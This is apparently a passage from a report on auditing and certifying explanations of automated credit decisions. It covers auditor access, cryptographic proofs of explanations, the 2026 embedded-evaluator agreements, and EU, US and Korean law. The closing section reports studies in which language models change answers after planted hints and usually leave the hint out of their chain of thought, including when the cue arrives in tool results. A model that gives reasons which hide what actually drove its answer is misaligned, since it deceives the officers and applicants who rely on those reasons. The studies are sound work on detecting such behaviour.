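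The theorems assume that the auditor takes cases as they arrive. An auditor who could submit invented applications could place 140 of them in the applicant's region instead of waiting for 145 million real ones. Doing so would remove much of the difficulty, but invented applicants may not resemble real ones, and the bank would still be supplying the answers.

### Why XAudit seems to find the opposite

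Explanations can also make an audit much shorter. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied an auditor who chooses inputs and receives a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that changing only that feature changes the decision for at least some people.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If the decision changes in 1 per cent of such pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one change. In general, the number of pairs needed grows with (1/ε) × log(1/δ), where ε is the share of changed decisions the auditor wants to be able to detect and δ is the accepted chance of finding none.

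A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cut-off. An auditor can check whether such a model gives postcode any weight with one query, if the answer is a truthful counterfactual explanation. This explanation gives the most similar application that would have received the opposite decision, and it changes each input in proportion to its weight. If debt has a weight of 3, missed payments 4 and postcode 0, the counterfactual changes debt and missed payments in the ratio 3 to 4 and leaves postcode unchanged.

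Other explanations help less. Yadav and colleagues found that, in the worst case, Anchors explanations of a linear model are no more useful to an auditor than the decisions alone, though typical ones greatly reduced the number of queries needed in their experiments. For a decision tree, where the explanation is the path of yes-or-no questions that led to the decision, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree.

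These results are consistent with the bounds of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg because *XAudit* assumes that the provider tells the truth, that both sides agree on the explanation method in advance, and that the auditor knows what type of model it is. The auditor can then rely on the explanations to learn about the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg instead ask whether the explanations are true. If a dishonest bank supplied one false counterfactual, an auditor using the single-query method could wrongly conclude that postcode played no part. Testing the 300 pairs requires no explanations, but it only shows how the model behaves in general and leaves each applicant's letter unchecked.

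### What more access would add

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend an independent auditor with more access to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the same case for AI audits generally and distinguish several degrees of access. The last column of the table applies these degrees to the loan letters.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do at the bank |
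|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Change a postcode and see whether the decision changes |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well | See how far the exact risk estimate moves, even if the decision stays the same |
| White-box | The model's parameters and all its internal workings | Recalculate the reasons for any letter without asking the bank |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data and internal test results | Find the line in the letter template that removes postcode |

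Full access here combines the last two. Casper and colleagues give several reasons for wanting both. An auditor with only black-box access cannot separate the model from any filters before or after it. The results depend on which inputs the auditor tries, and a developer who knows the tests can prepare for them. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can prove that there is none. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs also often fail to identify what caused a decision.

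Much of their evidence concerns attacks on image and language models, where internal access makes it far easier to find inputs that cause failures. A loan model with 20 inputs is simpler, and an auditor could learn a good deal about it from a few thousand well-chosen queries. The stronger reason for full access at the bank is that the fault may lie outside the model. In the earlier example, SHAP correctly ranked postcode first and a manager's rule then deleted it, which an auditor who could read the code would see immediately.

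Even with full access, the certifier still has to fix choices such as SHAP's reference group in the criteria.

### Secrecy and inspection on the premises

Providers often refuse full access because the model is a trade secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so their owners have strong reasons to guard the parameters, sometimes even from their own staff. Governments and developers also increasingly cite national security and misuse. A loan model is much cheaper, but a bank may still fear that competitors will copy it, whether or not the law lets it withhold reasons on that ground.

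An auditor can examine a model without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which the auditor can run any analysis on the provider's computers but cannot download the parameters. In another arrangement, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits the tests to run on the real system. Such interfaces are hard to design because some results that look harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. Providers therefore need a way to object to particular requests, and someone else has to rule on the objections.

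Inspection on the provider's premises is simpler. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules. Casper and colleagues think similar safeguards could make leaks by AI auditors about as unlikely as leaks by employees.

At the bank, an auditor could spend a few days in a locked room with the model, the SHAP software and the letter template. The auditor would bring 100 letters obtained directly from applicants, so that the bank could not choose them, and recalculate the reasons given in each. The remaining risk is that the model in the room is not the one that made the decisions. Rerunning the stored applications and comparing the scores with the bank's logs would help, but the bank also keeps the logs. Requiring the bank to file a digital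 fingerprint of each model version with the certifier before using that version would be safer.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Cryptography can extend that idea to every letter. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a customer check an explanation while the model stays secret. The bank first makes a commitment, which fixes the model's parameters without revealing them, so the bank cannot later swap them for others. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the customer verify that the bank carried out a calculation correctly on those parameters, again without revealing them.

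1. The bank publishes a commitment to the model's parameters. The settings of the explanation method are either public or part of the commitment.
2. The applicant submits her application with a random number. The software combines it with a random number to which the bank has already committed, and uses the result to generate the altered copies that LIME needs. The bank therefore cannot pick copies that produce a convenient explanation.
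3. The bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment.

If the check succeeds, the person checking the proof knows that the committed model produced both the decision and the explanation, and that the bank followed the stated procedure. To save time, the proof shows that the finished formula is close enough to the best possible one, rather than repeating the whole LIME calculation.

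Yadav and colleagues tested *ExpProof* on three public datasets with 14 to 23 inputs each, two of them about credit. With small neural networks and standard LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and took up 13 kilobytes. One version of the method averaged 1.17 minutes per proof. At that rate, a bank that refused 20,000 people a year would need about 16 days of computing on a large server to generate a proof for each refusal.

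The experiments also included a variant called BorderLIME. If an applicant is far from the approval line, the model may reject all the altered copies, so LIME has no difference in decisions to explain. BorderLIME first searches for a nearby application that would receive the opposite decision and explains the model there. Its explanations were at least as faithful as LIME's, but a proof took 4.85 minutes to generate and 0.30 seconds to check.

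The networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and the other models tested were forests of five or six decision trees. A bank's model may be far larger. Rounding the parameters to suit the cryptographic software also reduced the networks' accuracy by about one percentage point, which could matter more to a lender than the computing time.

Proofs for much larger models have recently become practical for a simpler task. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves that a particular language model produced a given reply. Without such a proof, users can't tell whether somebody has substituted another model, as Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters.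 A single processor generated proofs for about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an earlier proof system had taken 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

Each request of 1,024 tokens still needed a 19-megabyte proof. Generating the proof took 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model normally, and checking it took about 17 seconds on an ordinary computer. FlashProve does not prove anything about explanations, and a LIME explanation would require hundreds of model runs. But it suggests that model size will not rule out such proofs for long.

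A successful *ExpProof* check does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful and stable, and Yadav and colleagues say it needs to be both. If LIME's formula fits the model badly, the applicant receives a valid proof of a poor explanation. The system also does not protect her if the bank built the model to give misleading explanations. Showing that the bank trained the model honestly would take a separate proof.

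The proof also covers only the steps up to LIME's list of reasons, so it remains valid even if the bank leaves postcode out of the letter. The bank would have to send the list as well, or the certifier would have to test that last step. The proof doesn't check the input data either, so the system would correctly explain a decision based on another customer's missed payments. Cryptographic proofs are therefore most useful after an auditor has approved a model, an explanation method and its settings, because they show that the bank is still using what the auditor approved.

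### The access agreements of 2026

Two leading AI companies gave outsiders much deeper access in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so the evaluators would see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

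On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms, under which assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, and may talk to staff, depending on the assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that will include a review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

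Critics consider OpenAI's terms too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

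The evaluators in these agreements study risk, alignment and safeguards. They do not certify explainability or check explanations given to affected people against fixed criteria. Goodfire's work is the closest to explainability because it will analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The agreements still weaken the argument that secrecy rules out outside audits. If companies can give outsiders access to some of the world's most valuable models, a bank can probably let an auditor examine its scoring model for a week.

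Evidence shown to an auditor may not reach the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Apollo Research negotiated similar terms with OpenAI, which may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions.

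An auditor certifying a bank's loan letters would need the same rights. Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditor had. The bank's certificate should therefore state whether the auditor ran the model or only saw its outputs, who chose which letters to examine, and which conclusions rest on evidence the bank will not let anyone publish.

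## What the law requires an explanation to contain

An auditor with full access can find out whether a letter is true, but a true letter can still omit something the law entitles the applicant to know. Legal duties depend on who receives an explanation and what they need it for. This makes it difficult for a certifier to set one fixed criterion for all explanations, which would let lenders know in advance what they have to achieve. In the EU, a bank may have to keep a technical file for the authorities, instruct its loan officers and answer the applicants it refuses, all for a single credit model. A 300-page file may suit the authorities, but sending it to an applicant would break the rule that information for applicants must be concise.

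The law mostly distinguishes between kinds of recipient rather than between individuals. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, note that legal explanations need not be fully personalised and may address a category such as the average customer. A certifier could therefore set one criterion for letters to refused applicants and another for instructions to staff, provided the legal texts are precise enough to supply these criteria.

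### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such a decision if, for instance, it is necessary for a contract with that person. The person can then contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

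Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a company to tell people about automated decisions when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lets people ask for the information. Either way, the company must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Article 12 requires this information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

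These rules cover the loan model if software refuses everyone above 10 per cent. They may not apply if an officer weighs the score alongside other factors in each case. Applicants keep their rights when the lender buys the score from an agency. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

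### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The leading judgment on "meaningful information" is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her anything more.

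The agency lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, nevertheless concluded that the agency had told her enough, so CK challenged the council before Vienna's administrative court. By then there were clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, because it showed a very good credit rating while the refusal had been based on a bad one.

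An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency had to disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which it treated different data alike. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

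The judges ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the agency cannot withhold an explanation because the calculation is complex. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. They suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. They reasoned that the right exists so that CK can effectively contest the decision, which she could not do without understanding the reasons for it.

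The agency could not rely on trade secrecy to refuse outright. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

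### What the judgment means for the loan letter

The bank's letter about missed payments and debt does not meet this standard. SHAP attributed 8 of the applicant's 12 extra percentage points to her postcode, but she cannot tell from the letter that the model used it. The principles must be those the bank "actually applied", so the judgment requires what ISO/IEC calls a rationale rather than just a plausible justification.

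In a better letter, the bank could tell the applicant that her estimated risk was 18 per cent and the limit is 10. It could add that with an average applicant's postcode, her risk would have been 9 per cent and the bank would have approved the loan. With average figures for debt and missed payments, her risk would have been 13 per cent and the bank would still have refused. This letter contains no formula, and an auditor can check it by rerunning the model twice. The applicant can use it to contest the role of her postcode. Article 15 also entitles her to see the data the bank holds about her, which helps if the missed payments belong to another customer.

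The judgment leaves the certifier to decide how many inputs a letter must cover, how large a change it should describe, and what share of readers must understand it. Describing how different data would have changed the result is only one example of what a court might accept. The applicant does not automatically get the information needed to check that the explanation is true, such as other customers' scores, so an authority or a court may have to check it. The judgment gives a private certifier no right of access to that information, so the certifier has to obtain access by contract.

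### Four duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It divides the duties for these systems between the provider, which develops or markets the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both provider and deployer.

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex IV, including the system's design, logic and performance. The documentation has to show authorities and any outside assessor that the system meets the Act's requirements. For the loan model, it would describe how the bank trained the model, which inputs matter overall and how staff can interpret the output, but it would not have to explain any particular refusal.

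Article 13 covers information for deployers, such as the bank. A software company that sells the model to the bank has to supply instructions that describe the model's intended purpose, capabilities and limitations, and help staff interpret its output. For example, the company has to tell the bank if the model is unreliable for people with short credit histories.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They should be able to interpret the output correctly, remember that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. A loan officer therefore needs an explanation that helps her notice when the score is wrong. The test with planted errors measures whether an explanation does this.

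Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

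Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may mainly be used when a loan officer decides with the help of the score. The bank would have to tell the applicant why she was refused and whether the officer could depart from the score. "Main elements" is open to interpretation. If the officer simply followed the model, postcode was surely one of them. If the officer reconsidered the case and refused because of the debt, the bank could argue that debt was the main element, even though the model gave it little weight.

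### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues tried to quantify what these articles require. They selected ten explanation methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys and scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Three concern faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation includes only inputs that matter, whether it includes all of them, and whether it covers the model's full reasoning. Two concern robustness to small changes and to deliberate manipulation. The last two are brevity and level of detail. ChatGPT proposed initial scores, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature.

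A lawyer on the team decided which properties each article requires. A mandatory property has a weight λ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The rule is

category score = Σ ( λ × score / 5 ) / Σ λ

overall score = average of the category scores

A method gets no score if it cannot provide the kind of explanation the law requires. LIME, for instance, explains single decisions, so it cannot document a whole model under Article 11.

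For Article 86, the team requires an explanation to include all the inputs that matter and no others, to be stable and short, and partly to resist manipulation. SHAP scores 5 out of 5 on both measures of faithfulness, 4 on both measures of robustness, and 3 on brevity. These convert to category scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.80.

| Provision | Highest overall scores |
|---|---|
| Article 86, affected persons | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
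| Articles 13 and 14, deployers and oversight | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence plots 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, documentation | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence plots 0.70 |

RuleSHAP builds a set of if-then rules from SHAP values. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with an input. Under the same scoring rule, LIME would score 0.40 for Article 86.

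The results depend heavily on the team's reading of the law. Article 86 does not mention stability, brevity or manipulation, so the team inferred these requirements from the Act's aims and from commentary. It also decided that an explanation for an affected person need not cover the model's full reasoning. If a court disagreed, Anchors would drop from second place into a tie with RuleSHAP and another method.

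Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the ranking stayed the same, but they did not vary the property scores, which are at least as doubtful. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP a 4 for stability and LIME a 1, whereas Pereira and colleagues measured LIME as far more stable than Kernel SHAP. If SHAP's stability score were 1, its overall score for Article 86 would drop to 0.67, just below that of Anchors.

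The study is useful for choosing a method, but its scores are meant only for comparing the ten methods with each other. There is no pass mark, and the researchers acknowledge that the scores do not prove compliance. The scores also apply to methods, not to particular explanations. For example, the bank uses SHAP, which scored highest for all three provisions, but its letters still omit the postcode.

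### The postponement to December 2027

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force a week earlier and postponed them. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. Lawmakers delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

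The delay did not make the duties more precise. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendments left the Act's core obligations unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo considers the high-risk rules excessive and complains that the EU only gave itself more time.

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The European Parliament and Council neither amended nor postponed it, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that Annex III already names credit scoring and that this is enough, but the bank has the stronger argument. Read literally, the amended Article 111 excludes every credit model in use today, because it applies the Act to high-risk systems already in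 use before the new start date only if their design changes significantly from that date on.

The same rule means the bank may never owe applicants an explanation under the AI Act if it introduces its model before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. For now, a refused applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR, which the postponement does not affect.

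### Where the transparency standard went

At the European Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing European standards that are supposed to fill in the Act's general wording. A certifier might hope to find thresholds in them. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, those who follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

*prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), an entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), shows that one draft originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, which have since been separated. Part 1, prEN 18229-1, is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for public comment in May 2026 and now covers only logging. In March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still gave the title of Part 3 as "Transparency and human oversight". By August, when the German standards institute (DIN)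 published its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the title of Part 3, prEN 18229-3, was just "Human oversight". Comments on that draft closed on 7 October.

Transparency seems to have moved to its own draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an undated entry from a European standards project, lists prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency". DIN and ISS list the same number as "Accuracy and robustness", but their descriptions use wording from before the split, while StandICT.eu's description closely matches the 2026 drafts. The most likely explanation is that the committee renumbered the parts. It is unclear whether the transparency draft has reached public comment.

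The published headings of the logging draft cover which events a system should record, how to store the records, and which events point to a substantial change. Such records would make it easier for an auditor to rerun old decisions. The oversight draft has clauses on helping staff interpret outputs and on testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The testing clause could give certifiers a common test for loan officers, though the headings do not show whether it includes a pass mark.

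Neither draft covers letters to applicants, and the missing transparency standard may not cover them either. The presumption of conformity for high-risk systems applies to the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15, not to Article 86. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) is already available, but it offers a common vocabulary for information about AI systems.

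### Which systems need an outside assessor

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider has to complete a conformity assessment before putting a system on the market. For some systems, the assessment involves a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess the system itself |
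| Other uses in Annex III, such as credit, hiring and education | The provider |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the law for that product requires, often a notified body |

The skin-lesion classifier described earlier would probably need an outside assessor if a company sold it as a medical device. The loan model would not need one, because its provider would check its own quality management and technical documentation, then declare that the system complies. That assessment would not cover the loan letters, because Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the deployer. A certificate for the letters would therefore be voluntary, and authorities could still investigate the bank.

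### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law is older and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, cover adverse-action notices, which lenders send when they refuse credit. A lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant and must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach the required score. These rules apply whether a person or a program made the decision.

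Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender used a scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to credit. The manager who deleted postcode from the letters would have broken this rule. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

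It also describes how a lender can find the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just qualified. In the scorecard described earlier, the bank refuses anyone with 6 points or more, so the people who only just qualified have 5 points. The table compares the refused applicant's points on each factor with the average for that group. The averages are illustrative and add up to 5 across the five factors.

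| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Debt | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Short credit history | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Short time in current job | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Postcode must come first on the applicant's list of reasons. An auditor with the scorecard and the averages would get the same result, which makes this the most testable of the legal rules. A lender may also compare her with the average of all applicants, or use any method that gives substantially similar results, so a certifier should specify the comparison group, as it should for SHAP. Comparing applicants factor by factor assumes that each factor has its own points. For a model whose inputs interact, the nearest equivalent would be SHAP with applicants who were only just approved as the reference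 group.

In other respects, US law requires less than the EU judgment. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. An applicant may therefore learn that missed payments mattered without learning whether a year of paying on time would be enough to get credit.

Federal examiners already check these notices when they inspect banks, often by comparing a sample with the application files. Regulation B sets no acceptable error rate, but it excuses clerical, mechanical or electronic errors if the lender can show they were unintentional and that it had reasonable procedures to prevent them. The lender must correct such errors once it discovers them.

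### South Korea's duty to plan explanations

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so it already applies, unlike the EU's high-risk rules. It classes loan screening as a high-impact use. A company offering a high-impact system must, as far as is technically feasible, prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. The Act also encourages, but does not require, companies to have high-impact systems certified beforehand.

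An auditor can check whether the plan exists and whether the company follows it. But the duty is close to what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers, so an auditor who confirmed compliance would learn little about the letters themselves. Because the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, a company with a complicated model could also argue for explaining less, an argument the Court of Justice ruled out for the GDPR.

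### Whether any rule supplies a threshold

Several of these laws contain conditions that a particular explanation either meets or fails, but none sets a numerical pass mark for certifiers to apply.

| Rule | What an auditor can check | What the certifier has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The explanation shows which of the person's data counted and describes the procedure actually applied | How many inputs to cover, and how many readers must understand |
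| AI Act, Article 11 | The file contains everything listed in Annex IV | How accurate its account of the model must be |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Staff have instructions for interpreting the output and can override it | How often they must notice a wrong score |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Which elements are the main ones |
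| US Regulation B | The letter includes every principal reason | Which comparison group to use, and where the principal reasons end |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The company has a plan for explanations and follows it | What is technically feasible, and how accurate the result must be |

Regulation B is the closest to a ready-made test, because its commentary gives a method for choosing the reasons, a comparison group and a rough limit on the number of reasons. A certifier in Europe could borrow the method and also require an explanation of how different data would have changed the result, as the EU judgment suggests. The criterion would cover only letters from lenders to people they have refused, so it would be fixed for one recipient and one purpose. This answers the objection that legal duties vary too much for certification, but only for schemes this narrow.

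The certifier would still set the pass marks. Under the checklist's fidelity rule, a bank passes if 95 of 100 sampled letters give the right main reason. The people who received the other five could each have a valid legal complaint, since their rights do not depend on whether the bank explained its decisions correctly to everyone else. A certificate based on that rule should state the error rate the rule allows and should not describe the letters as legally compliant.

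## Whether language models' accounts of their reasoning can be audited

A loan applicant has the same legal rights whatever software her bank uses, but most of the tests described so far are designed for a model that turns a fixed list of inputs into a score. Suppose the bank also gives its loan officers an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads the application, fetches a credit report and looks up the lending policy. It then writes a page recommending approval or refusal, with reasons, and the officer makes the decision.

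The checklist for the loan letters fits this assistant poorly. When an auditor resets an input of the scoring model, the change in the score can be measured, but the assistant writes a page of text, and two pages with hardly a sentence in common can contain the same recommendation. The scoring model also has only 20 inputs, each with an average value to substitute, while the assistant may receive 30 pages of emails, bank statements and policy, and an email has no average value. An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by recording only the recommendation (approve, refer or refuse) and changing one fact in the file at a time.

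The assistant's ability to explain itself is harder to deal with. Unlike the scoring model, the assistant writes its own reasons in fluent prose, and an officer will probably find them convincing whether or not they are true.

### Chain of thought

Chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Users first prompted models to write it with phrases such as "Let's think step by step", and developers now train reasoning models to write it at length before they answer. The bank's assistant may therefore produce both a chain of thought, which the officer may never see, and the reasons in the recommendation as accounts of each case.

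Either account can be a justification without being a rationale. Suppose the assistant recommends refusing a self-employed applicant and cites her two missed payments. The lending policy supports refusal on that ground, so the justification is sound. But the file also contains an email in which a branch manager complains about self-employed borrowers. The email belongs in the rationale because the assistant would have recommended approval without it.

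A chain of thought is more plausibly a rationale than an explanation written afterwards, because the model reads its own text as it continues and the text can therefore affect the answer. But much of the computation happens in numbers inside the model and need not appear in the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research showing that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task, but that models often keep writing long after the answer is settled.

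An auditor can test whether a model's chain of thought affects its answer by altering the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them. If the bank's assistant still recommends refusal after an auditor changes "two missed payments" to "no missed payments" in its chain of thought, that step probably did not produce the recommendation.

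### Planting a cue

The more common test checks whether the account leaves something out. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a cue that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the tester checks whether its account mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they put several solved multiple-choice questions before the real one, with the options in the solved questions rearranged so that the right answer was always A. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning task, and such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

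Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and a piece of code that seemed to reveal the answer key. Some hints were right and others wrong. When the models used a hint, Claude's chain of thought mentioned this 25 per cent of the time on average, and R1's 39 per cent.

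The appendix to *CRoS* (2026) sets out a cleaner version that an auditor could adopt. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without help, adds a hint towards a wrong answer, and leaves the questions open-ended so that the model is unlikely to land on the hinted answer by luck. Then

disclosure rate = accounts that admit the hint's influence / answers that changed to the hinted one

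Some researchers think this rate is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. No account of a complicated decision includes everything that affected it, but what the account does include may still be true. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a falsehood, but it matters less for loans. US law requires lenders to give every principal reason for a refusal, and a fact that reversed the recommendation is surely one of them.

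Chance also affects the rate, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and so can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the auditor runs the self-employed applicant's file 20 times without the manager's email and 20 times with it. The assistant recommends refusal 3 times without the email and 14 times with it, and 9 of those 14 recommendations mention the email. The raw disclosure rate is 9/14, or 64 per cent. But about 3 of the 14 refusals would have happened anyway, so the true rate could be as high as 9/11, or 82 per cent. An auditor who ran each version only once could not estimate how many refusals would have happened without the email.

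### Results from 2026

Newer studies test models in conditions closer to the work of an assistant that fetches its own documents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In each scenario, the model received a cue about a preference, such as that the user was politically conservative, and then answered a question on which that preference might matter, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The cue came either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call (a request the model sends to another program). It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

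Gema and colleagues also set a stricter standard than earlier studies. They required the chain of thought to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, so merely mentioning the preference did not count.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when the user supplied an identically worded cue, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All of them also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Both conditions apply to the manager's email, because the assistant would fetch it with a tool and have to infer what the manager wanted.

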